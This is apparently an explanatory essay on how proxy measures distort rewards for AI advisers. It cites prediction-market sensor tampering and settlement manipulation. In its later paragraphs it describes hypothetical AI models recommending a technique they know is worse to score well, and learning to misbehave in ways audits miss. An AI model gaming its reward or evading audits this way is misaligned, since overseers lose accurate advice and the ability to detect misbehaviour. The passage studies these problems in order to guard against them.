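An early indicator provides an outcome grade for the early result, but only a guess about the later one. A full-time course for unemployed people may lower their earnings for the first few months, while they study instead of working, but raise them for years afterward. A model rewarded for recommending whatever raises earnings within three months would learn to reject the course. The developer can check how well the indicator predicted long-run results in past programs, but the model might learn to recommend policies that improve the indicator in ways those programs never did. For a new kind of policy, there may be no past programs to check.

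### Changing the measurement instead of the result

Instead of scoring forecasts, a council could reward the adviser when burglaries fall. Hudson describes earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer showing that an adviser paid in proportion to the benefit will choose the best option. But the council has to state what it wants as a number, and the adviser then gains whenever that number improves. If the number is recorded burglaries, making burglaries harder to report would improve it without preventing any.

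People already seem willing to tamper with measurements for money. On 15 April 2026, the recorded temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose above readings elsewhere in Paris. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Polymarket user who had bet on a high of 22 degrees Celsius won $21,398, and that meteorologists determined the rise couldn't have been natural. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports a second such spike that month. The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police.

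*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) documents a subtler case on Polymarket, which offered bets on Bitcoin's price over five minutes. Some bettors traded Bitcoin itself in the final seconds to push the price in their favor, and the price moved back within ten seconds. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling these bets on an average over 60 seconds, and the manipulators' profit fell from $3,168 to $6 per manipulated round. A developer can similarly protect rewards by averaging over time or using several independent measurements. For example, a household survey would count burglaries that the police didn't record.

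A measurement can also mislead without any tampering. Arun gives the example of asking an AI which auditing technique will best find misaligned behavior in other AI models. Developers can't easily count the real cases a technique misses, so they measure success on test models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Suppose one technique catches 90% of the test models but only 30% of real cases, and another catches 70% of the test models and 60% of real cases. An AI rewarded on the test results has an incentive to recommend the first, even if it knows the second is better in practice.

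Waiting longer doesn't fix this, because the delayed grade comes from the same test models. New test models built by a separate team would help if the models resembled real cases more closely. Real failures discovered later would be better evidence, but the count would still omit the cases that every technique missed.

Arun expects the problem to worsen if developers use such forecasts to train other models. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever the forecaster predicts that the model will pass a future audit. The model could earn that reward by behaving well, or by learning to misbehave in ways the audit won't catch.
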